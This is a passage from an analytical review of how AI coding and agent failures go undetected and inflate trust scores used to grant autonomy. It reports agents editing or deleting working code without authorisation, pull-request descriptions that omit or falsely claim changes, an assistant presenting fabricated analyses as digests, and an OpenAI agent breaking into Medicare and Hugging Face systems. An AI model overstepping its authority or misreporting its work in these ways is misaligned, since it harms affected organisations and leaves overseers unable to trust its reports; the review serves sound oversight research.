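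Developers also write code that isn't needed to pass the tests. Judged by the tests alone, 88.7% of the code blocks in an agent's average patch were needed, compared with 86.4% for developers. With the probes added, the figures were 92.5% for agents and 97.0% for developers. But the probes use the developer's solution as the standard, so almost any developer block that changes behaviour counts as needed. Counting agents' blocks the same way raises their figure to 97.8%, slightly above the developers'. The study therefore gives little reason to think that agents over-edit more than people do. No human reviewers judged the blocks, so it is unclear how many of the 2,717 a maintainer would have wanted to keep.

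The objection is much weaker when an agent changes or removes code that already works. Wynter also gave the agents the five correct pull requests, with 25 runs per model and the same instruction to review them and fix any problems. Working alone, Haiku edited the code in 16 runs, Sonnet in all 25 and Fable in 20. Some of these edits may have been improvements, but in its other five runs Fable deleted a correct feature that somebody had just written. The instruction may have led the agents to expect a problem, but people often give agents instructions like that.

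An unrequested edit should not count as a failure by itself. It makes sense to set aside added tests and documentation, then ask the people responsible for the code whether they wanted the remaining changes. They can only answer if they know about those changes, and they often learn about them mainly from the agent's own description.

### Descriptions that do not match the change

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with code in 23,247 agent pull requests from the AIDev dataset. They scored each pull request from 0 to 1 using three rough signals: whether the length of the description suits the amount of changed code (weight 0.3), whether the pull request changes the types of file the description mentions (0.4), and whether the wording suits the type of task (0.3). They classed pull requests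 that scored below 0.61 as highly inconsistent.

By this measure, 406 pull requests (1.7%) had highly inconsistent descriptions. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for Copilot. In a sample of 600 that two researchers labelled by hand, the score had a precision of 0.742 and a recall of 0.548, so about a quarter of its flags were wrong and it missed nearly half of the real cases. If those rates held for the whole dataset, the true number would be about 550, or 2.4%. The rates may not hold, because the researchers chose the sample to cover the range of scores instead of drawing it at random.

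The researchers manually classified what was wrong with the descriptions of 432 partly or wholly inconsistent pull requests. The most common problem, in 45.4%, was a description that claimed changes the agent had not made. In another 22.0%, the description left out significant changes, and in 18.8% it was generic or unfinished text.

Leaving a change out of the description is more dangerous to other people's work than claiming a change that wasn't made. If the agent's description reads "fix rounding on invoices" and the pull request also deletes the spreadsheet export, a reviewer who relies on the description will approve the deletion without knowing about it. A false claim leaves existing code as it was, though people may believe a problem has been solved when it hasn't. Omissions were the most common problem for Cursor (52.8% of its classified cases) and Devin (41.0%), while false claims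 made up 74.0% of Copilot's cases.

The merge rule counts some of these cases as failures. Maintainers merged 28.3% of the 406 pull requests with highly inconsistent descriptions and 80.0% of the others. However, 234 of the 406 came from Copilot, and maintainers merged only 8 of those. They merged 107 of the 172 from the other four agents, or 62%, compared with about 82% of those agents' more consistent pull requests. Outside Copilot, then, the merge rule still counts most pull requests with highly inconsistent descriptions as successes.

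Comparing the description with the full list of changes, including every deleted file and function, exposes omissions. The score Gong and colleagues used is too coarse to catch them. A long, accurate account of a bug fix that omits one deleted function could score well on all three signals, so we can infer little from the 1.7% about how often agents remove code without reporting it.

### Scoring authorisation apart from consequence

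Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, use a rubric with two scores, each from 1 to 10. The deviation score measures how far the agent went beyond what the user had authorised. The consequence score measures how serious its unauthorised actions were, based on whether they can be reversed, how important the affected systems are, and whether the effects spread beyond the agent's workspace. A single failure label cannot record that an agent did something useful without permission, or that it did something forbidden that was easy to repair.

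The rubric determines what the user authorised from the literal request, explicit limits ("only touch parser.py"), permissive instructions ("clean it up while you're in there") and approvals from earlier in the session. It then applies three tests to each questionable action: whether the task required it, whether it would surprise a reasonable user who read the full list of changes, and whether it crossed a limit the user had stated.

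An agent gets a higher deviation score if it acts silently. Asking first lowers the score, and so does telling the user about the action and how to undo it, but only if the action is reversible. The agent has a stronger obligation to ask when the stakes are higher, so acting silently on something serious raises both the deviation score and the consequence score.

In the export example, the agent went well beyond the request to repair a file, and further still if its description didn't mention the deletion. The consequence is fairly small if the file is still in the version history and no customer has used the export yet. If the agent had deleted the only copy of a month's invoices, both scores would be high.

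The rubric excludes the quality of the result from both scores. An unauthorised rewrite that improves the code gets the same scores as a botched one that went equally far and affected the same systems. A company can therefore accept a useful edit and still record that nobody had approved it. Scoring requires the session transcript as well as the final code, so unlike an outcome measure, it depends on someone having kept a record of the agent's steps.

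Lim and Neo had a language model apply the rubric to 900 continuations of real coding sessions by three models. About 70% received the lowest overeagerness score, and the models' averages ranged from 1.38 to 1.53. In a third of the continuations, the simulated user only asked questions and never requested a change. On a narrower yes-or-no test, the judge found that the models edited files anyway in 6% to 31% of these, depending on the model.

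A person who checked ten of these verdicts disagreed with three. In all three, the agent had edited only comments or documents. The written test covered any edit to a file, but the person did not count these edits as real changes. A company would have to settle which edits matter before it could compare one agent's scores with another's.

### Undo operations that erase later work

Once a company discovers an unwanted edit, the obvious remedy is to undo it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, show that the undo can do more harm than the edit. In their tests, a program saved a copy of a private text file, an agent's edit changed the file, and in some cases another person's edit followed. They then tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit:

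- **Whole-file restore** puts the saved copy back, whatever has happened since.
- **Guarded restore** puts the saved copy back only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit.
- **Three-way merge** uses the saved copy, the version that the agent left and the current file to remove only the agent's edit. If a later edit changed the same lines, it stops and leaves the decision to a person.

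| Method | No later edit | Later edit in another paragraph | Later edit on the same line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-file restore | Restores the original | Erases the later work | Erases the later work |
| Guarded restore | Restores the original | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |
| Three-way merge | Restores the original | Removes only the agent's edit | Leaves the file alone |

Each result was the same for all four test files, which differed only in their characters and line endings.

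Suppose the agent wrongly changes the first paragraph of a contract on Monday, and a colleague adds a delivery date to the third paragraph on Tuesday. On Wednesday, somebody restores the copy saved before the agent's edit, which removes both the agent's mistake and the delivery date. A check that the file matches the original would pass, but only because the colleague's work is missing. Identity matching, which detects reversals by comparing hashes, would also record a perfect reversal of the agent's edit. Only a comparison of the file just before and just after the restoration would show that some of the deleted text was not the agent's.

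Waghmare and Sufi found the same problem in other systems. In a database, an agent created a table, someone else added a row, and the undo deleted the table. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, but the new row was lost. In Git, they tested an undo that moves a branch back by one commit. When a colleague had committed after the agent, the undo removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's, although the colleague's file survived on disk.

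These are small, constructed tests in which the edits always came one after another, so they show that an undo can erase later work but not how often this happens. Checking for later changes before undoing prevented the loss in every case tested. But when the check stops an undo, the agent's mistake stays in place and somebody has to deal with it by hand.

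## Which failures are never corrected, and so never counted?

The labelling rules all depend on a later event, such as a revert, a fix or an outage, and some failures never cause one. Suppose the company asks its agent for a monthly list of unpaid invoices, and the agent leaves out every customer who pays in a foreign currency. The total is too low but believable. The finance team plans the month around it, nobody compares it with the ledger, and when the thirty-day window ends, the task is labelled a success. A feature the agent deleted can also stay missing if no customer asks for it.

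Researchers often call such failures silent, but whether a failure is silent depends on the measure used. A manager who only counts finished tasks will miss a patch that fails the project's tests, even though anyone who runs the tests will see the failure. The tests, in turn, may miss a security hole that a security scanner catches. Studies of silent failures therefore count different things, depending on which measure missed the failure.

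### Wrong patches on every attempt

The crudest outcome measure is whether the agent delivered anything. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) compared this measure with test results on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified. Four models each attempted every problem five times, for a total of 1,000 runs, and another 750 runs tested prompts meant to prevent errors. These are the 1,750 runs that Jarmak reported. Mehta recorded a "silent semantic failure" when a model submitted a patch on all five attempts at a problem and none passed the tests.

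| Model | Runs with a submitted patch | Runs that solved the problem | Problems with a silent semantic failure | Share of failed runs from those problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 of 50 | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 of 50 | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 of 50 | 16% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 of 50 | 80% |

GPT-5 failed in 139 of its 250 runs, and 95 of those failures came from the 19 problems it got wrong every time. A rule that counts a run as a failure only when the agent submits no patch would catch none of the 139, because GPT-5 submitted a patch in every run. The same rule would catch about 75 of Gemini's 125 failures, a sensitivity of 0.6. It would also rank Gemini last of the four models, although Gemini solved more problems than GPT-5.

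Mehta is generous in describing Gemini as failing honestly, by abstaining. On the five problems where Gemini never submitted a patch, it kept repeating the same commands, and on four of them it ran almost to the limit of 250 steps. It seems to have got stuck more often than it abstained.

Running the agent several times and checking whether the results agree does not help much, because an agent that is wrong tends to be wrong consistently. On almost every problem, a model either succeeded on all five attempts or failed on all five. Mehta also found that a model's wrong patches for one problem resembled each other far more than they resembled patches for other problems, and concluded that the model keeps misreading the problem in the same way. The resemblance is weak evidence for that conclusion, because any two attempts at the same problem, right or wrong, are likely to edit the same file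 and use the same names.

Prompting also made little difference. Asking the model to explain the bug before editing changed GPT-5's success rate from 44.4% to 46.0% and Claude's from 65.2% to 64.8%. When asked to write a failing test first, GPT-5 had a success rate of 44.0%, though the number of problems with a silent semantic failure fell from 19 to 16.

In a separate test, Mehta repaired the bug before the agent started but still gave it the original bug report. The right response was to leave the code alone, but the models submitted a patch in 60–90% of runs, with 50 runs per model. A count of finished tasks would include each of these patches as a repair.

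All of this assumes the benchmark's tests are correct. In a February 2026 audit, OpenAI found flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified, so some patches that Mehta counted as wrong may be right. The eight problems that no model solved on any run are the most suspect. Mehta attributes these failures to descriptions that point away from the real fix, but tests that reject valid solutions would produce the same pattern. But when METR asked maintainers to look at failing patches for 27 problems, they found a wrongly rejected patch for only one of the problems. Flawed tests probably explain a minority of the failures, although only one of METR's three projects is among Mehta's five.

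Three of the four models date from 2025, so the success rates are out of date as a guide to current agents. But a model of any age can deliver an incorrect patch, and companies will still be tempted to count deliveries because they rarely have a ready-made test for each task they give an agent.

### Defects behind passing tests

Running the tests removes the failures that Mehta counted, but others remain. METR looked for them in August 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model now long out of date. The agent attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Each task had taken people between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent's solutions passed the original developers' tests, which it had not seen, in 38% of runs (±19 percentage points).

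METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's pull requests, one per task, and judged that none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed all the tests, but one of these still got the core function wrong. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or substandard documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to bring a pull request that had passed the tests up to standard.

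Only the pull request with the wrong core function is clearly a missed failure. The other three did the job, but not the way these projects expect, and a company with looser standards might accept them. Four cases are far too few to estimate a rate.

METR's larger 2026 study has a similar ambiguity. Maintainers would have refused roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests. Four maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests from agents without knowing who had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of those, so a refusal is a noisy label for failure. METR allowed for this by dividing the agents' acceptance rate by the human one. The adjusted rate was still about 24 percentage points below the share of solutions that passed the tests. The maintainers' reasons for refusing ranged from poor style to code that broke something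 else or did not solve the problem.

Security flaws are a purer case, because code can have one and still do everything the team asked for. A typical test checks the program's result on ordinary input, while an attacker sends input that no ordinary user would. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a program built a system command from text that a user had typed, so an attacker could add commands of his own. The agent limited the text's length and renamed some variables, but left the dangerous command in place. The tests passed because they used only harmless text.

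Bai and colleagues gave 150 security-related tasks to seven agent frameworks, which are programs that organise the steps of a language model's work. All seven ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so these results are history too. Of 1,030 usable runs, 252 produced code that passed the functional checks but looked dangerous to an automatic scanner or to a scoring formula. The researchers then read each one and confirmed 170 as silent failures:

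- In 82 cases (48.2%) the agent left out a protection that the task called for.
- In 52 (30.6%) it introduced a vulnerability that the original code did not have, such as a password written directly into the program.
- In 36 (21.2%) it added a protection that an attacker could get around.

Dividing 170 by 1,030 gives 16.5%, but this doesn't estimate how often agents write insecure code, because the researchers picked tasks for their relevance to security and, in later rounds, looked for kinds of failure that were still rare in their collection. The 1,030 runs could also contain more flaws than were counted, because nobody read the code that neither the scanner nor the formula had flagged.

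Four of the frameworks divide the work among several agents, often including a reviewer. They produced 115 of the confirmed failures, and in 87 of those a reviewing agent had approved the flawed work or at least failed to stop it. The collection contains only flaws that remained at the end, so any that reviewers caught and removed are missing from it. The 87 cases show that a reviewer's approval does not guarantee sound work, but they cannot be used to estimate how many flaws reviewers catch.

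A flaw of this kind is recorded only when someone exploits it or happens to find it, which may take years. Even then, the change that introduced the flaw may not be labeled a failure, because SZZ cannot trace a fix back to that change if the fix only adds the missing protection.

### Faults without an error message

An agent can also do everything correctly but with bad information. Agents depend on tools such as databases and booking systems, which sometimes break. If a tool times out, the agent sees an error message, but if it returns an outdated exchange rate, nothing shows the agent that the rate is wrong.

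In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) deliberately broke such tools to see what agents would notice. Six models worked through 24 tasks in simulated settings such as travel booking and share trading. In most trials, one tool failed once. Three kinds of "loud" fault produced an explicit error because the tool timed out, disappeared, or rejected the call as if somebody had renamed one of its settings. The "quiet" fault let the call succeed but altered the answer, for example by shifting a number by 20–60% or dropping an item from a list. Kraishan ran 1,920 trials and analysed 1,694, leaving out those in which the agent never triggered the planned fault.

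| What the tool returned | Trials in which the agent treated the result as a problem | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A correct result | 26.8% | 17.8% to 36.5% |
| An error message | 91.3% | 88.3% to 94.1% |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 45.7% to 71.2% |

Agents noticed 58.8% of quiet faults, a rate 32.5 percentage points lower than for loud ones. Even that figure may overstate their ability to detect quiet faults, because they also reported a problem in about a quarter of the trials where the tool had worked properly. Some of their reports after a quiet fault presumably had nothing to do with the altered value.

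Checking the final state of the system would hardly have revealed the quiet faults. After a quiet fault, the simulated environment ended in the same state as in a clean run of the same task 60.4% of the time. Two clean runs matched each other only 63.3% of the time, so the faults made no detectable difference to the final state. Kraishan points out that a wrong value the agent only reads can change what it reports without changing what it does. If a service agent misreads a balance and tells a customer that she owes €70 instead of €100, the account stays correct, and no later record shows the mistake unless she compares the message with her bill.

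Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, noticed faults 9.3 points less often than standard models from the same families, though the gap was clear in only one of the three. Instructing the agent to check every result made no measurable difference, but Kraishan tried this with only one family.

The measure is imperfect. Another language model read what the agent wrote after the fault and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Its judgment matched Kraishan's own in 86% of 92 trials. An agent that noticed a strange value but didn't mention it is counted as not having noticed, though the effect is much the same for a company that reads only the agent's messages. The agents' models were from 2025 or slightly earlier, and newer ones may notice more faults.

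### Work reported as done

Experiments like these last minutes, but an unusually detailed record from one system shows how long a silent failure can go on in practice. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner through messaging apps. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu recorded 22 incidents in which the system was failing while every automatic indicator showed it as healthy. It had 4,286 unit tests and 827 further checks at the time.

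Several incidents involved work that had not happened. In one, the assistant was supposed to write a weekly review, but the call to the language model failed. A simpler backup program strung some leftover headings together and sent those instead, and the status file recorded that the model had run. The result looked enough like a review to pass casual inspection for weeks. In another case, Wu's team of one human and one AI collaborator built, tested and registered a daily analysis job but forgot to add it to the schedule. Because the job never started, it logged no errors for a monitor to find.

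The checks could fail in the same way. A mismatch between two field names caused 67 of them to run empty code for months, and empty code always passes.

Wu describes an incident of a kind specific to language models. A malformed character caused a request to fail, and the error messages ended up in the notes the assistant was meant to summarise. The model turned them into a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models) and sent it to the user as an ordinary digest. A conventional program would probably have printed the error messages unchanged, and the user would have seen at once that something was wrong.

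The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. In the 13-hour case, the user saw nothing when the assistant replied, which is hard to overlook for long. In the 60-day case, a backup could not write to an external disk because the operating system denied it access. The operating system also blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that the diagnosis recorded as normal. A thirty-day observation window would have ended halfway through this failure, before anyone noticed it. According to Wu, the delay depended less on how complicated the code was than on how far the fault was from anything a test or monitor checked.

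A person reading the assistant's output discovered about 70% of the failures, with remarks such as "this digest looks shallow". Unit tests discovered almost none, partly because Wu only recorded failures that the tests had missed. Wu also set aside half an hour a week to read the output critically. Few companies could do the same for every agent, and an agent that changes thousands of files a week produces more than anyone could read.

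The record covers one system with one user. Wu classified the incidents with Claude, the AI collaborator that also drafted the paper, so no independent person has checked the classification. The delays are best read as examples of what can happen.

### Harm to people outside the organisation

In Wu's system, the person who suffered from a failure could also report it. But an outsider harmed by an agent may not notice, or may not know whose agent was responsible. For example, the company's agent might check a supplier's website for price changes and send so many requests that the site slows down for an afternoon. The supplier might blame its hosting provider, and the company's records would show only a completed task with correct prices.

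A more serious case came to light in September 2026. An OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending had got into non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence of events from emails and messages the government later released to parliament.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
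|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 24 September | News of the breach becomes public | 97 |

Some reports date the breach to 18 June, probably because of the time difference with the United States.

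OpenAI found the Medicare portal breach because Hugging Face had detected a different one. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI did not know its agents were responsible until Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI, according to the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI then reviewed its earlier training incidents and found the one involving the Medicare portal, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports.

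The Australian government had not detected the breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would look into why its systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* also quotes him explaining that the email came four weeks after the internal record because OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first.

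This was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so the case is weak evidence of how often a company's billing or service agent would do such a thing. It does show that a failure can go unrecorded for a whole observation window when nobody complains. On 19 July, thirty days after the breach, neither OpenAI nor the agency had any record of a failure. If the run had been judged only by whether the agent answered its question about medical spending, those files might even have helped it succeed.

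Much of the delay seems to have come from a lack of monitoring. OpenAI has since begun to monitor its models in real time during training tests, with an alarm for unintended internet use. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company then alerted New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours.

### What a catalogue of silent failures leaves out

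A catalogue of silent failures can include only those that someone eventually noticed, which is a form of survivorship bias. Wu acknowledges that the 22 incidents exclude any failure still unnoticed when the study ended.

The omission makes the delays look shorter than they are. For example, 20 silent failures might begin on the same day, with ten noticed after 10 days, five after 60 days, and five never. A catalogue compiled after 56 days would list ten failures, with an average delay of 10 days. One compiled after 90 days would list fifteen, with an average delay of about 27 days. Both would leave out the five that last longest. Wu's assistant had been running for only about three months when the last incident was recorded, so the data could not include a failure that went unnoticed for half a year, however common such failures are.

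The Kaplan–Meier estimator cannot correct for this, because nobody knows how many silent failures are still running. Those failures are missing from the data entirely, which statisticians call truncation. Wu calls the delays "right-censored", but censored cases would have been recorded. Correcting for truncation requires assumptions about the failures nobody has seen.

The catalogue is also a poor guide to how people should search for failures. A human reader found about 70% of the failures in Wu's catalogue, but that figure covers only failures that somebody found, so it doesn't show that reading the output is a very good method. A reader could hardly have found a failure that leaves no trace in the output, such as a security hole, and the mix of failures that nobody found may be quite different.

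For the same reason, a rising count of incidents can mean people are searching harder. By October 2026, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. It was spending over $500,000 a day searching old records for more, according to Information Age. The Straits Times reports that the review goes back to November 2025. A company that had never searched its records could report no incidents and look safer.

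Experiments avoid this bias by fixing the total in advance. Kraishan planted every fault, so the data include the roughly 41% of quiet faults that agents missed as well as the ones they caught. Mehta ran the tests on every patch, including those that looked finished. However, a planted fault or a benchmark problem may be easier or harder to notice than the failures in a company's own invoices, and no experiment can measure how many failures those invoices contain.

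## How do missed failures distort a trust score?

Most trust scores count a change without a failure label in the agent's favour. When the agent leaves foreign customers out of the list of unpaid invoices and nobody notices, its score goes up. The damage depends on how the company computes the score and what it uses the score to decide.

### From labels to a score

The plain share of changes without a failure label works badly for short records, because an agent with three changes and no labelled failures scores 100%, the same as an agent with 3,000. The usual remedy is to add a few imaginary outcomes, called prior counts, to the real ones:

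score = (successes + α) / (successes + failures + α + β)

Here α is the number of imaginary successes and β is the number of imaginary failures. With one of each, a new agent starts at 0.5, and three successes raise its score to 4/5, or 0.8. After a few hundred changes, the imaginary counts hardly affect the score. Statisticians call this a Beta–Bernoulli score. A Bernoulli trial is an event with two possible outcomes, and the Beta distribution describes how plausible each possible success rate is, given the outcomes so far. The score is the mean of that distribution.

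*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposed this score for online marketplaces, with α and β both set to 1. It lets feedback on a large sale count for more than feedback on a small one, and it adds a forgetting factor that reduces the weight of old feedback as new feedback arrives. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) adapts the method to language models that negotiate with each other. The models count good and bad events in the public transcript, and ordinary code computes the trust score.

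Jøsang and Ismail warned that people may not bother to leave feedback and that negative feedback is hard to elicit. In their system, a sale without feedback adds nothing to the count of positive or negative feedback. A company that scores its agent from failure labels counts a task without feedback as a success, so missing feedback does more harm there than in the marketplace.

*ANNEAL* (Hakim, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a Beta–Bernoulli score to decide whether an agent should keep a repair to its own procedures, such as a new check, before booking a hotel, that the company card is not blocked. The score applies to the repair, not to the whole agent. It starts at 2/3, with α = 2 and β = 1. A human approval adds five successes and a denial adds ten failures. The system flags a repair for rollback if its score is below 0.3 over ten tasks.

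If the ten tasks are the repair's first, that rule requires at least nine failure labels, since eight would leave the score at 4/13, or 0.31. If a repair fails every time and the labels have a sensitivity of 0.4, the chance of nine or more failure labels in ten tasks is about 1 in 600. If a human approved the repair beforehand, even ten failure labels would leave the score at 7/18, or 0.39. Hakim and colleagues observed no rollbacks in their experiments, so the rule has had little testing.

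*AgentCap* (2026) uses a different formula, in which a normal outcome closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1, and an anomalous outcome multiplies the score by 0.7. An agent starts at 0.8, loses the authority to write data after two anomalies in a row (0.39), and is moved to an isolated environment after three (0.27). One recorded anomaly lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.56, and the agent then needs 79 normal outcomes to recover. If the system mistakes the same anomaly for a normal outcome, the score rises to 0.802. The harsh penalty is meant to make the system cautious, but it also makes the score depend more on whether a failure is detected.

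### From a score to permissions

Common advice now is to relax approval requirements as an agent shows that it performs well. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* gives a detailed method, which scores an agent from 0 to 100 over its latest 50 actions using a weighted average of accuracy, safety, consistency, compliance and efficiency. The score determines the agent's tier.

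| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| T1, probation | 0 to 40 | Read and list only |
| T2, supervised | 41 to 70 | Write, with human approval for high-risk actions |
| T3, trusted | 71 to 90 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review |
| T4, autonomous | 91 to 100 | Everything, with an audit only afterwards |

Every agent starts at T1. To enter a higher tier, it must hold a score five points above the bottom of that tier's range for a whole window of 50 actions. It is demoted immediately if its safety score drops below a separate floor, however good its other scores are.

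Slow promotion and fast demotion are sensible, but both depend on somebody recording the failures. If a company keeps the window and the thresholds but scores only the share of actions without a failure label, an agent can reach the 96 points that T4 requires with at most two labelled failures in 50 actions. An agent that fails one time in ten has an 11% chance of staying within that limit if every failure is labelled and there are no false alarms. If only 40% of failures are labelled and 1% of successful actions are wrongly labelled as failures, the chance is 55%. The agent must also hold the score for a whole window, which makes both chances smaller.

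AWS also uses the judgment of human operators. If they reject 30% of the actions an agent proposes, its safety score cannot exceed 70. This signal is valuable because it doesn't depend on later events. However, an agent promoted to T4 no longer waits for approval, so humans lose many of their chances to reject its actions. This loss can raise a plain success score even when the agent hasn't improved. If sensitivity was 0.7 under human review and falls to 0.4 after promotion, the score of an agent that still fails one time in ten rises from 92.1% to 95.1%. AWS partly guards against this by inserting test cases with known answers.

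### How large the error is

Labelled failures come from two sources. If *p* is the true failure rate, a share *sp* of all changes are failures that the rule catches, and a share *f*(1 − *p*) are sound changes that it labels by mistake. The observed failure rate *q* is the sum:

*q* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this the classical misclassification relationship and applies it to language models that grade other models. In the running example, where *p* = 0.10, *s* = 0.4 and *f* = 0.01, the relationship gives *q* = 0.04 + 0.009 = 0.049, so the score is 95.1% rather than 90%. With these labels, an agent passes a 95% threshold on average if at least 89.7% of its changes are sound.

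Sensitivity can be lower than 0.4. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined deployed agents that handle customers' transactions. A language model checked their conversations and caught about a fifth of the kinds of failure. If a labelling rule caught a fifth of individual failures and raised no false alarms, an agent that fails one time in ten would score 98%, and a rule that caught nothing would give every agent 100%. *Catching One in Five* therefore treats a reported failure rate near zero as no evidence about the true rate unless humans have checked independently.

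Some systems count each failure several times as a precaution. Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, combine a Beta score with a forgetting factor and a heavier weight ω on failures. If successes arrive at a steady rate ρ, the score settles at

T = ρ / (ρ + ω(1 − ρ))

If failures count triple and the labels are correct, the trust score of an agent that succeeds 90% of the time settles at 0.75. Nipu and colleagues prove that the score never settles above ρ, and therefore call it conservative. But ρ is the success rate in the labels, which can be higher than the true rate. With the running example's labels, ρ is 0.951 and the score settles at 0.87, still below the true 0.90. With the rule that catches a fifth of failures, ρ is 0.98 and the score settles at 0.94, above the true rate. Nipu and colleagues' proof assumes that the success signal is "noisy but informative",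 and they tested the scheme only in simulations.

False alarms lower the score, making it too low overall whenever *f*(1 − *p*) is larger than (1 − *s*)*p*. In the running example, that happens when the false-alarm rate is above 6.7%. The unchecked later-fix rule, which labels a change a failure if a fix soon edits the same file, had a false-alarm rate of about 19%. At that rate the agent would score 78.9%, about 11 points below its true score.

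At a false-alarm rate of 6.7%, false alarms and missed failures cancel and the score is 90%. This doesn't justify trusting the rule, because 60 of every 100 failure labels would be wrong. The errors also cancel at only one failure rate. An agent that fails 20% of the time would score 86.7% under the same rule, instead of 80%.

For very reliable agents, false alarms matter more than missed failures. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes the same point about rare kinds of forbidden content. When 0.1% of items break a policy and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the flagged items don't break the policy. Similarly, with *s* = 0.4 and *f* = 0.01, an agent that fails once in 500 changes scores 98.9%, and one that fails five times as often scores 98.6%, only 0.3 points lower.

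### More data, same error

A Beta score comes with an interval that shows how uncertain the score is. The table follows the agent from the running example, starting from α = β = 1, with the number of labelled failures expected at its observed rate.

| Changes | Labelled failures | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 94.1% | 88.8% to 97.8% |
| 1,000 | 49 | 95.0% | 93.6% to 96.3% |
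| 10,000 | 490 | 95.1% | 94.7% to 95.5% |

After 100 changes, the interval still includes the true value of 90%. After 1,000 it no longer does, and after 10,000 the company appears to know its agent's reliability to within half a point. The interval accounts for the uncertainty from having a limited number of labels, but not for errors in those labels.

Requiring statistical confidence before promotion only delays the mistake. If the company promotes an agent once the lower end of the interval is above 93%, this agent fails the test after 100 changes and passes it after 1,000.

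Repeating the measurement doesn't help either. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* proposes four checks on a recorded benchmark score, including whether repeated runs give similar scores. A labelling rule that misses the same kinds of failure every time would pass that check. The other three are more likely to expose the problem, because they test whether the agent earned the credit, whether its account was honest and whether the grading supports the score.

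### Changes too recent to have failed

A trust score will be too high if its rule counts new changes as successes straight away, even if the rule eventually catches every failure. The effect is largest for an agent whose workload is growing. For example, two agents might each fail one time in ten, with every failure labelled one month after the merge.

The first agent makes 100 changes a month. After six months it has made 600 changes, and the 500 older ones have produced 50 failure labels, so it scores 91.7%. The second agent makes 10 changes in its first month and doubles its output every month, reaching 320 in the sixth. It has made 630 changes, but the 310 older ones have produced 31 failure labels, so it scores 95.1%. When its growth stops, its score will fall towards 90%, and the company may conclude that the agent has got worse.

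Scoring only the latest work makes this worse. AWS scores an agent's latest 50 actions so that the score reacts quickly to a change in its behaviour. A busy agent might merge 50 code changes in a single day, and almost no revert or bug report would arrive in time to count. A forgetting factor has a similar effect. If each new change shrinks the weight of all earlier ones by 2%, the latest 50 changes carry 64% of the total weight, though they have had the least time to go wrong. The company can leave out changes whose observation window is still open, but then the score no longer reacts quickly.

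### Agents in the wrong order

When labels miss a larger share of one agent's failures than another's, the worse agent can get the better score. Agent A fails on 8% of its changes, and the labels catch 90% of those failures. Agent B fails on 12%, and the labels catch 40%. The labels have a false-alarm rate of 1% for both agents.

| Agent | True failure rate | Sensitivity | Observed failure rate | Score |
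|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 0.9 | 8.1% | 91.9% |
| B | 12% | 0.4 | 5.7% | 94.3% |

A company that requires 93% would promote B and keep reviewing A. The difference in sensitivity may have nothing to do with the agents' skill. A may work on the payment page, where customers complain within the hour, while B works on internal tools that few people open. Or the agents may fail in different ways. In Wynter's experiment, a rule that checked only whether the planted defects were gone caught 86% of the smallest model's failures but 36% of the largest model's, because the largest model more often removed a defect by deleting the feature.

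The same thing happens when a company chooses among many agents. If ten agents all fail one time in ten, and the labels catch between 20% and 90% of failures depending on the agent, the scores range from 90.1% to 97.1%, and the agent whose failures are missed most often ranks first.

A company that only wants to know which agent is better might reply that a constant bias does no harm. This is correct as far as it goes. The formula for *q* can be rearranged as

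*q* = *f* + (*s* − *f*)*p*

If *s* and *f* are the same for every agent and *s* is larger than *f*, agents with higher true failure rates always have higher observed rates, so their ranking stays correct. The multiplier *s* − *f* is Youden's J. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends it for choosing AI judges because it measures how well a judge preserves the true differences between models.
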